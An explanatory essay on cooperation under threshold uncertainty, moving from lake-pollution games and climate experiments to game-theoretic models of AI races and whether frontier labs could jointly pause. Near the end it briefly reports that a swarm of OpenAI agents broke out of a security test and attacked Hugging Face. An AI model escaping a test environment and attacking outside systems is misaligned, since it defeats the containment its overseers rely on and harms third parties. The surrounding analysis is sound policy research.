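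Suppose first that the farms don't know how much a foul lake would cost them, only that it could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, with an average of 1. The extra bag still triggers the whole loss at once, so it still costs the farm 1 on average, and a farm that cares only about averages faces the same choice as before.

Now suppose they know the loss but not the threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between *A* and *B* bags.

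1. The total left out so far is somewhere between *A* and *B*, and a farm considers leaving out one more bag.
2. That bag decides the outcome only if the threshold lies between the old total and the new one. The chance of this is 1/(*B* − *A*).
3. If a foul lake costs the farm *X*, the bag saves it *X*/(*B* − *A*) on average.
4. The farm should leave the bag out only if *X*/(*B* − *A*) is more than the bag costs.

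If the threshold lies between 35 and 45, each bag a farm leaves out within that range saves it an expected 0.10 and costs it 0.08. Once the others have brought the total into the range, each farm therefore does best to keep leaving out bags. It is an equilibrium for all five farms to leave out nine bags each, in which case the lake is certain to stay clean and each farm ends up with 0.28. A farm that instead spread all its bags would expect only 0.10. It is also an equilibrium for no farm to hold back, so the farms still have to trust each other. The game remains a threshold game, with the top of the range as the target.

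If the threshold lies between 30 and 50, its average is still 40, but holding back a bag now saves the farm only 0.05. Spreading all ten bags is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, and the farms are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody holds back, each farm gets zero. If all five hold back all their bags, each gets 0.2, but a farm that spreads its ten bags while the others hold back all of theirs gets 0.5, because the lake still has an even chance of being saved.

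The dividing line is a range equal to *X* divided by the cost of a bag, which is 12.5 bags here. At the old cost of 0.02 it would be 50 bags, as many as the farms own, so uncertainty would have been harmless. The dividing line is different for the group as a whole. In the wide range, leaving out one more bag saves the five farms 0.25 in total, about three times what it costs, but the farm that leaves it out gets only a fifth of that saving.

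### Ten players and four kinds of knowledge

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, costing €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, to represent the gradual benefits of cutting emissions. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. (Everyone also had €20 in reserve, so nobody could leave in debt.)

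The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, but they weren't binding. Then all the students chose their actual contributions at the same time. They had practised five times in other groups, but they played for real only once.

The game had four versions. In the first, the threshold was 150 chips. In the second, the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In the third, the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. Afterwards, a computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values while the students watched. Both ranges extended a third above and below their averages, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be compared fairly.

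| | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 8 of 10 | 152 | 14.7 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 149 | 14.4 | 156 |
| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 166 | 15.8 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 15.5 | 80 |

Groups that didn't know the threshold talked about giving more than groups that did, but gave half as much. The wheel spin that set the threshold hardly mattered, since 16 of these 20 groups contributed 100 chips or fewer and were certain to lose. The other four still had an 80% to 93% chance of losing, and all four lost.

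The incentives explain most of this. With a threshold of 150, a player who had planned to give 15 chips could save at most €5.25 by giving none. The smallest possible loss was €10, so doubt about the size of the loss gave nobody a reason to defect. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, giving an expensive chip, worth €1, reduced the player's expected loss by 15/100, or €0.15. Together with the €0.05 that every chip paid, the player got back €0.20. The group as a whole got back €2, so the ten players would have done best to give all 200 chips and end up with €10 each, besides the reserve. But a player who kept the expensive chips while everyone else gave everything could expect €18.

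When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Both failures in the version with no uncertainty happened because one player gave far less than promised. When players didn't know the threshold, most gave less than they had pledged (82% with only the threshold uncertain and 75% with both). Only about a third proposed the best target of 200. Others said a lower figure seemed more credible and so more likely to encourage people.

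Earlier experiments on shared resources had suggested that groups can also fail because people who are unsure how large a resource is tend to overestimate it and take too much. But when Barrett and Dannenberg asked their players to guess the threshold, the guesses were close to the true average, so wishful thinking probably didn't cause the collapse. Most players also described themselves as averse to risk, but their attitude to risk had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

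The success with known thresholds may also help explain why half the groups in the 2008 collective-risk game failed at a 90% risk of loss. Barrett and Dannenberg regard that result as a failure to coordinate by players who could not communicate. The two games differ in other ways too, but players in the known-threshold versions at least had good reason to keep their pledges.

### How narrow the range has to be

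In this experiment, an expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns, so the dividing line is a range of 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. The students faced a range more than six times as wide, so the result doesn't show that cooperation fails whenever the threshold is uncertain.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in another experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups were almost certain to cross the threshold when the range was wider than the dividing line, but often avoided crossing it when the range was narrower.

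The same two economists also asked whether an uncertain catastrophe is at least better than no catastrophe at all as a reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, add a version in which chips bring only the gradual benefit of €0.05. In theory, self-interested players give nothing either way. In fact, groups gave 49 chips on average without a threshold and 77 with an uncertain one. (The figures for the uncertain threshold match those of the 2012 study, so the new evidence is the 49.)

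Fear of catastrophe raised contributions, and a quarter of the players facing an uncertain threshold gave some of their expensive chips. But the average group still fell 23 chips short of the lowest possible threshold, so its extra chips increased the gradual benefit without helping to prevent the catastrophe.

### When the odds are unknown too

The students in these experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. People who worry about real tipping points often don't know the odds. Economists call the situation *risk* if the odds are known and *ambiguity* if they are not.

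Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, compared risk and ambiguity about the threshold with 180 students in the ten-round climate game. If a group missed the threshold, its members were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money. The threshold was either €120 or one of 13 values from €0 to €240, in steps of €20. Under risk, a bag held four balls for each value. Under ambiguity, a student who didn't know the purpose had distributed the 52 balls among the values as they liked, and nobody else, including the experimenters, saw the distribution until the end.

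| | Average total | Lowest and highest total | Groups giving at least €100 | Groups giving at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | €121 | €120 to €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Risk | €101 | €58 to €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ambiguity | €83 | €26 to €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Under risk, the groups did much better than self-interest predicts. If players care only about their own expected earnings, they contribute at most €40 in total in equilibrium. The best total for the group is €100, very close to what the average group gave. Beyond that, another €20 reduces the risk by one part in thirteen, but the players have too little money left to protect for this to be worthwhile. Even a group that gives €100 therefore fails in seven draws out of thirteen.

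Restraint held up better here than in the Magdeburg game with chips because the range started at zero, so even the first €20 reduced the risk of catastrophe, whereas the first 100 chips did nothing to reduce it. The players also had ten rounds to see whether others were contributing. Under both risk and ambiguity, groups that gave more in the first round also gave more in the other nine. The group that finished with €26 gave €6 in the first round, and the group that finished with €118 gave €14. Under ambiguity, average proposals did not correlate significantly with what the group later gave.

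Such correlations don't prove that a good start causes later generosity, since a group with generous members will both start and continue well. But the players' own explanations also suggest a causal effect. Among those who knew the threshold, 3% said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% under risk and 40% under ambiguity.

Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is especially damaging, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that uncertainty in general does harm. Ten groups per version is a small sample when totals vary so much, and the gap between risk and ambiguity is not statistically significant after controlling for first-round payments and proposals.

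### When each player knows a different part

Sometimes each player has only part of the information needed to work out the threshold, but the group together has all of it. In *Crossing the Point of No Return*, Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011) tested such a case with 384 students in Jena. Players in groups of four each had 10 points to keep or contribute, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each group member. Each player received a signal between 3 and 8, and the threshold was the sum of the four signals. If the group fell short, everyone lost 9% of their earnings in one version and 50% in another.

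In half the sessions, all four players got the same signal and so knew the threshold. In the other half, each player knew only their own signal. In theory this difference shouldn't matter, because a group reaches the threshold exactly if every member contributes their own signal. At a loss of 50%, contributing this way is an equilibrium with either kind of signal. At a loss of 9%, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

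As expected, contributions stayed fairly steady when the loss was 50% and declined when it was 9%. But with the 50% loss, groups with private signals reached the threshold significantly less often than groups with common signals.

Fairness seems to have been the problem. Suppose the signals are 3, 4, 7 and 8, so the threshold is 22. If everyone follows their signal, the player with the 3 earns 15.8 points and the player with the 8 earns 10.8. Someone with an 8 can guess that the others probably have lower numbers and may feel entitled to give less. At the 50% loss, players with an 8 gave about 7.3 points in the first period if they knew everyone else had an 8 too, and about 6.2 if they didn't. Players with a 3 gave slightly more when the signal was private, 4.4 points compared with 3.8. When players cut high contributions by more than they raised low ones, the group missed its target.

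In the private version with the 50% loss, 7% of strategies matched the signal exactly at all six possible values, compared with 20% in the common version. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that people need accurate information and need to believe that everyone else has received the same information.

### When uncertainty increases restraint

McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that players contribute more when the threshold is less certain if the benefit is valuable enough. His players make an all-or-nothing choice, as the farms did in the original lake game.

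When five farms know that three must hold back to save the lake, a fourth has no reason to join three that already do. If the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, the fourth farm has a one-in-three chance of being the one that saves the lake. It gains by holding back if doing so costs less than a third of what the lake is worth to it. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, every farm has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal, whatever the others do.

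The table shows the largest number of farms that hold back in a pure equilibrium. The costs and ranges come from McBride (2010), *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*.

| Cost of holding back | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two lines of research agree. With *w* equally likely thresholds, a farm has a 1/*w* chance of being pivotal, and restraint survives if this chance exceeds *c*. This is the *X*/(*B* − *A*) condition again, with farms in place of bags. While the condition holds, players hold back more as the range widens, because they aim for the top of the range. Once the range is too wide, they stop holding back altogether. Barrett and Dannenberg chose a range far too wide for restraint to survive, while McBride draws attention to ranges narrow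 enough to sustain it.

More restraint isn't necessarily a better result. At a cost of 0.15 each, five farms give up 0.75 in total to be certain of saving a lake that three could have saved for 0.45 if they had known the threshold. The uncertainty does provide security in that case, because each farm gains 0.05 on average by holding back even if none of its neighbours do, so the tipping belief disappears.

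McBride's result also requires a threshold that the group can reach. Suppose the five farms knew that all of them had to hold back, and then learned that the number needed might be four, five or six. If it were six, there would be no sixth farm to hold back. This may be why Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport found in a 2001 experiment that uncertainty could raise contributions when the average threshold was low but reduced them when it was high.

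If some thresholds are more likely than others, the players may stop partway through the range. Suppose the chances of a threshold of two, three, four and five are 20%, 50%, 25% and 5%, and restraint costs each farm 0.2. Four farms hold back, but the fifth doesn't, because it would be giving up 0.2 for a 5% chance of saving the lake. That 5% is worth 0.25 to the group, so the farms would be better off collectively if the fifth held back too. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990), by Nitzan and Romano, finds that this kind of underprovision is common, and that it always happens when there is enough uncertainty.

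In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the theory, McBride (2004) suggests that graded contributions would avoid the problem, since a small contribution is worth making for even a small chance of success. This is doubtful, because halving a contribution halves what the player gives up but also roughly halves the chance that it is decisive. The farms with a threshold between 30 and 50 bags still do best to give nothing, even though they can give as little as they like.

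McBride tested the theory on students in Los Angeles, in groups of five that changed every round. Keeping a token was worth 1, and a success was worth 3 or 6 to each player, so the cost of contributing was a third or a sixth of the benefit. These are the average numbers of contributors from the eighth round on, with the prediction in brackets.

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
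|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.67 (3) | not tested | 2.30 (0) |
| 0.17 | 3.43 (3) | 3.45 (4) | 3.56 (5) |

The averages change in the predicted direction, but only slightly. In the seven sessions where the range changed halfway through, contributions moved as predicted in four and the opposite way in three. The top row comes from a single session. McBride's statistical tests also treat every decision as independent, although the same people decided up to 30 times, so even the modest significance he reports is probably overstated.

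The last column is a useful check on the players' reasoning, because the best choice there doesn't depend on what anyone else does. At the lower cost everyone should have contributed, and 70% of the choices were contributions. At the higher cost nobody should have contributed, but half of the choices were still contributions. McBride also asked the players what they expected of each other. They contributed more often when their answers implied a higher chance of being pivotal, but the rate rose gradually, with no jump at the point where contributing began to pay. If people respond to uncertainty this gradually, they will miss some of the gains on the good side of the line, and they may also show a little restraint on the bad side, as the Magdeburg students did.

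McBride (2004) adds that a group might prefer not to find out where its threshold lies. In the lake example, with a cost of 0.15 and a threshold anywhere from one to five, each farm holds back and gets 0.85 for certain. If the farms learned the true threshold but could not assign roles, Bolle's argument about randomising players implies that none could expect more than 0.85 in a symmetric equilibrium, and they could do much worse. If they can agree on who holds back, they gain from knowing the threshold, since on average two of them could be exempt.

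### Early warnings and agreed lines

If a wide range ruins cooperation, one remedy is to narrow it. Scientists look for early-warning signals that a system is close to tipping, such as a lake recovering more slowly from small disturbances. But narrowing the range may not change anyone's behaviour until holding back a bag saves a farm more than it costs. Suppose a bag again costs 0.08 and the threshold lies between 30 and 50. If a survey rules out everything below 35, a bag saves a farm 0.067, and the farms still do best to hold nothing back. If the survey rules out everything below 38, a bag saves 0.083, and restraint by all five becomes an equilibrium.

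A warning also has to come early enough to act on, and there may be little time left once a system is visibly close to tipping. The Jena experiment suggests that it is better to publish a single figure for everyone than to let each player rely on private evidence.

The other remedy is for negotiators to agree on a number inside the range and treat it as the threshold. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord did something like this when it recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the figure to come from science because one chosen by politicians wouldn't be credible. The 2°C target didn't have the effect of a known threshold. A year later, in Cancún, countries added that the target might have to be 1.5°C, and their pledges by then were almost certainly too weak to keep warming below 2°C.

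In the lake example, agreeing on such a line doesn't change a farm's incentive to fall short of it. Suppose the threshold is between 30 and 50 bags and the five farms agree to leave out 45. A farm that leaves out one bag fewer than it promised saves 0.08 and loses 0.05 on average, just as it did before the agreement, because the agreement doesn't change the point at which the water turns foul. If the danger doesn't begin at the agreed line, falling slightly short of it adds only a little to the expected loss, and every farm knows that the others face the same incentive.

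An agreed line can still help when the range is narrow enough. If the threshold lies between 35 and 45, the farms already have a reason to hold back together, and with a public target of 45, each knows what to expect from the rest. An agreed line can also help if the farms punish anyone who crosses it. Suppose the weather moves the threshold within the wide range every year, and a foul lake recovers by the next spring. The farms could agree that if anyone spreads a bag, all of them go back to fertiliser for good. A farm that defects gets 0.5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that stays gets 0.2 every year, so the agreement holds if next year's payoff counts for at least 60% of this year's. The farms then hold back because of what their neighbours would do, so they have to be able to see each other's fields. If a foul lake never recovered, the threat would add nothing once the damage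 was done.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend looking for other ways to turn the dilemma back into a coordination game. At the lake, a penalty of just over 0.03 per bag spread would cover the gap between what restraint costs a farm and what it saves. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. An international treaty on oil pollution set equipment standards for tankers, which became more worthwhile to adopt as more countries adopted them. Neither treaty depended on knowing where a natural threshold lay, though each country still had to expect enough others to take part.

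## Models of AI races in which restraint pays only if others join

In an AI race, a developer holds back by slowing or pausing work that would put it ahead. Older models mostly explained why developers wouldn't do this. Patent-race theory, from the late 1970s on, linked competition to the speed of research, and in a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the prize for finishing first leads developers to sacrifice safety. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a similar explanation, modeling the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, although coordinated restraint would leave everyone better off.

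Two papers from 2026 find that restraint can be an equilibrium too. In both, a developer that races endangers itself along with everyone else, so it may prefer to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full-speed development. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

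The paper compares two patterns of play. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader either pauses at once or races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses. In both cases it waits until safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at the same rate as safety.

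The leader can wait because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. A follower adds no risk until it catches up, and by then it has the same reason to stop.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 6% and lowers its rival's by 3%, and that safety advances at half that speed. A firm that slows to the speed of safety on its own gives up 3% a year in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets back 1.5%, so slowing together costs each firm 1.5% a year.

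These two costs are the cutoffs in the main result. With α for the gain from a firm's own progress, β for the loss from its rival's and *g* for the speed of safety as a share of full speed, they are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare that risk with the cutoffs. If the risk grows with distance, they use the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. The table gives values in years of current profit for two firms that both start at the threshold.

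| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 11.8 | Racing |
| 2% | 11.1 | 11.8 | Both |
| 4% | 9.1 | 11.8 | Pacing |

At a risk of 1%, both firms earn more by racing, so they don't have a coordination problem. Everyone else may be much worse off, but the firms in this model count only their own profits. At 2%, the firms are in a stag hunt. Each would pace if its rival did, but if the rival never slows down, pacing only loses the lead. At 4%, racing is no longer an equilibrium, since a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

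Even then, the firms may race if they start too far above the threshold, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause and waiting means giving up growth. In the example, two evenly matched firms would wait up to 1.8 years for safety to catch up if the risk is 2%, and up to about six years if it is 4%. If safety would take longer than that, they race and never stop. A pause may therefore no longer be worthwhile if the firms delay it.

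Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.6% and 1.2%, and a 2% risk would rule out the racing equilibrium.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys what it has built. Pacing then depends on each firm's threat to race if it discovers that the other has raced, and a longer delay lets the first to race build a bigger lead before the other responds. In the example, pacing survives a delay of up to about 4.6 years at a risk of 2%, but only about ten months at 1.6%, just above the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a firm's internal work could shorten the delay. They also assume that internal systems create no risk until deployment, which leaves out accidents inside a laboratory.

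### Two states and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that could develop superintelligence. Each chooses once between a moratorium and a race. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth less, and in the harshest case nothing. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured on the same scale, so *C* = 4 means that a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.

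One state still wins when both choose the moratorium, so "moratorium" here means slow and careful development, not a permanent halt.

Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. In a contest between two evenly matched states where the loser gets nothing and capability largely decides who wins (an uncertainty setting of 0.1 in the model), each state wins half the time if both make the same choice. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. With *C* at 4, these are the expected payoffs.

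| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| This state races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

The 0.20 is the expected payoff for a state that races against a careful rival. The racing state wins 82% of the time, and a win gives it 1 with probability 0.85 and a loss of 4 with probability 0.15, an average of 0.25. The rest of the time its rival wins and it gets nothing.

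This is another stag hunt. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause. If *C* were only 2, that threshold would rise to 79%. Whatever its rival did, the state would race if *C* were below 1.6 and pause if *C* were above 8.9.

The thresholds change when one state is ahead. The table shows the values of *C* that lead to each outcome, with everything else as before.

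| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. A frontrunner with a big lead gains little from racing, so it pauses at a fairly low *C*. The laggard gains the most from cutting corners, and in the third column it races while the frontrunner pauses.

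A smaller prize favours restraint. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A less predictable contest also favours restraint, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

The model helps show what a state would have to believe, but it doesn't provide a value for *C*. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that the perceived cost is rising. These show that people are worried, but they don't measure how bad a government thinks catastrophe would be relative to victory. The 15% figure is a rough choice from surveys that vary widely, and in the formulas it determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors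 work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* differs from this model mostly in its assumptions about payoffs. It treats the loss of a leading position as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only a future possibility. It also assumes that investing more always brings a strategic advantage while competitors advance. For states that make these assumptions, *C* is effectively below the lower threshold, and both models predict a race.

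*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience, the risk a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the lead. An impatient developer might go too fast even without a rival, and a promise of restraint from its competitors wouldn't change that.

### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a race in pairs. Each person ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that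 tied split the prize.

A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

People chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The difference between 10% and the other two levels was statistically significant, but the experimenters added the 10% version later. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were not. A separate test of people's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

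The payoffs may explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% deterred so few people. Two people who play safe in all nine rounds can each expect 59 units. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that person finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The risk of a setback is then only 10%, so that person can expect about 99 units.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a person was behind raised their odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the regression leaves out what people did in the first round. After rounds in which the person had chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect is reversed, with people who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

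The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is stronger. When a player's own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival's last move was unsafe than if it was safe (*p* = 0.002). People seem to have responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own more reliably than they reacted to their position.

In this game, however, a setback hurts only the winner who suffers it, so one player's restraint doesn't protect the other, and there is no shared disaster if both race. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how people behave under competitive pressure, but it doesn't test whether they would hold back together to avoid a common loss.

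### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-person race. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

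The models also varied less than the human players from one race to the next. A clustering algorithm found eleven patterns of play in the records. The human players showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but about half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to some models' prompts saying that their company's executive was either very willing or very unwilling to take risks. The rate of unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the very willing executive, depending on the model. The human players' measured risk attitudes had almost no relation to their choices.

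It isn't clear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models, so we can't conclude from a low rate of unsafe play that a model considered its options and preferred safety.

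Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of companies, and the payoffs and prompt length also changed with that number.

This version has more than two players but no threshold. In each round the companies divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and those that develop safely give up 1 unit. With five companies, choosing safety leaves a company 1.23 units worse off in that round if none of the others choose it and 1.29 if all of them do, with the losses for other numbers in between. A company's only reason to develop safely is its own risk of a setback, and no company's choice ever decides the outcome for the group.

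### From two players to five

In the two formal models, when restraint depends on trust, joint restraint ends if either player refuses. Similarly, if the danger depends on the most advanced developer among five firms, all five must hold back, because any one of them can cause the disaster by racing (*k* = *n* = 5).

A moratorium requires more trust among five players than between two. In the two-player game at *C* = 4, a player needed to think its rival was 31% likely to pause. If there are five evenly matched players with the same payoffs, and a single racer among the other four does as much harm as the one rival did, that 31% applies to all four pausing at once. Assuming they decide independently, the player must think each is about 75% likely to pause. At *C* = 2, the requirement rises from 79% to 94%. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium,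 but they don't model this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that spreading a fixed pool of resources over a more fragmented industry shifts more of those resources towards speed.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms don't all have to hold back at the same time, because a firm below the frontier can race without adding to the danger. If three of five firms were level at the front and two were well behind, only the three would have to pause at first. The other two would have to stop if they caught up, which would raise the number of firms that must hold back from three to five. The leaders would therefore have to trust the followers to stop later, when the followers would have more to lose by stopping than they do today.

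Suppose one firm can race safely, perhaps because inspectors can watch one racing firm closely but not two. Four of the five must then hold back, as in the lake example, and holding back again lowers a firm's payoff by 0.2. But unlike the farms, the firms compete with each other, so a lone racer would take business from those that held back. If each of them loses 0.3 this way, the payoffs are as follows.

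| Other firms that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This firm holds back | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| This firm goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from holding back | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The signs are the same as in the lake example, and exactly four firms holding back is still an equilibrium, but each of the four gets only 0.5. The tipping belief rises from 0.45 to 0.54, and the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium falls from 97% to 92%. If the lone racer reduced each other firm's payoff by more than about 0.53, the only symmetric equilibrium would be for everyone to race. If the reduction were above 0.8, even four named firms would stop holding back, because each would rather race and accept the disaster than lose business to the fifth.

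When all five firms must hold back, no firm can profit from the others' restraint by racing alone, because it would destroy its own profits too. But the tipping belief is then 0.67, and a single firm that doesn't believe in the danger can destroy everyone's profits. An exemption protects the group against one such firm, but lets that firm profit from the others' restraint.

With two firms, the threat of a race keeps both pacing. The exemption also weakens that threat because, as in the lake example, when the first firm leaves, the other four do better to keep holding back than to punish it.

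The lone racer would probably also gain some of what the others lose. If it gained all of it, 0.3 from each of four firms, it would get 2.2, and no symmetric equilibrium with any restraint would remain. Four specific firms could still hold back and get 0.5 each, but all five would first have to agree on which of them gets the 2.2.

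## Would a joint pause by frontier AI developers be a threshold game?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development because, they said, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they wanted a mechanism for later use, not an immediate slowdown. They argued that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

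In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but none offered to stop. By "pacing", Amodei means taking enough time to make each model safe, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A pause is still the simplest case to analyse, and most of the analysis also applies to an agreed slowdown.

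Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the common description of the developers' situation. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does best by racing no matter what the others do, and trust between them won't help. In a threshold game, developers could hold back without being forced to if enough of them trusted each other. A joint pause is a threshold game only if five premises hold.

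| Premise | Game if the premise fails |
|---|---|
| The safety benefit comes in a step once enough developers pause | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Developers outside the pause cannot soon fill the gap | Deadlock |
| Each developer values a successful joint pause above its own cost | Deadlock |
| Each developer can see who is holding back | A game of simultaneous choices, or a prisoner's dilemma if secret work stays hidden for long |
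| The number of developers that must pause stays the same | A shirker's dilemma, in which nearly every newcomer must pause too |

*Deadlock* is a game in which the players would rather all race than all hold back. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, they have nothing to gain from an agreement to hold back.

### Does the benefit come in a step?

Amodei's biggest worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. If disaster becomes possible once any developer reaches that point, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei accepted this in November, arguing that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. A pause would then bring its benefit only if every developer held back, which makes the game a stag hunt.

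Other dangers add up gradually. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. A developer that stops running risky tests prevents its own accidents, even if its rivals keep running them.

For dangers like these, a pause resembles restraint on the lake with no critical level, and Axios has the right name.

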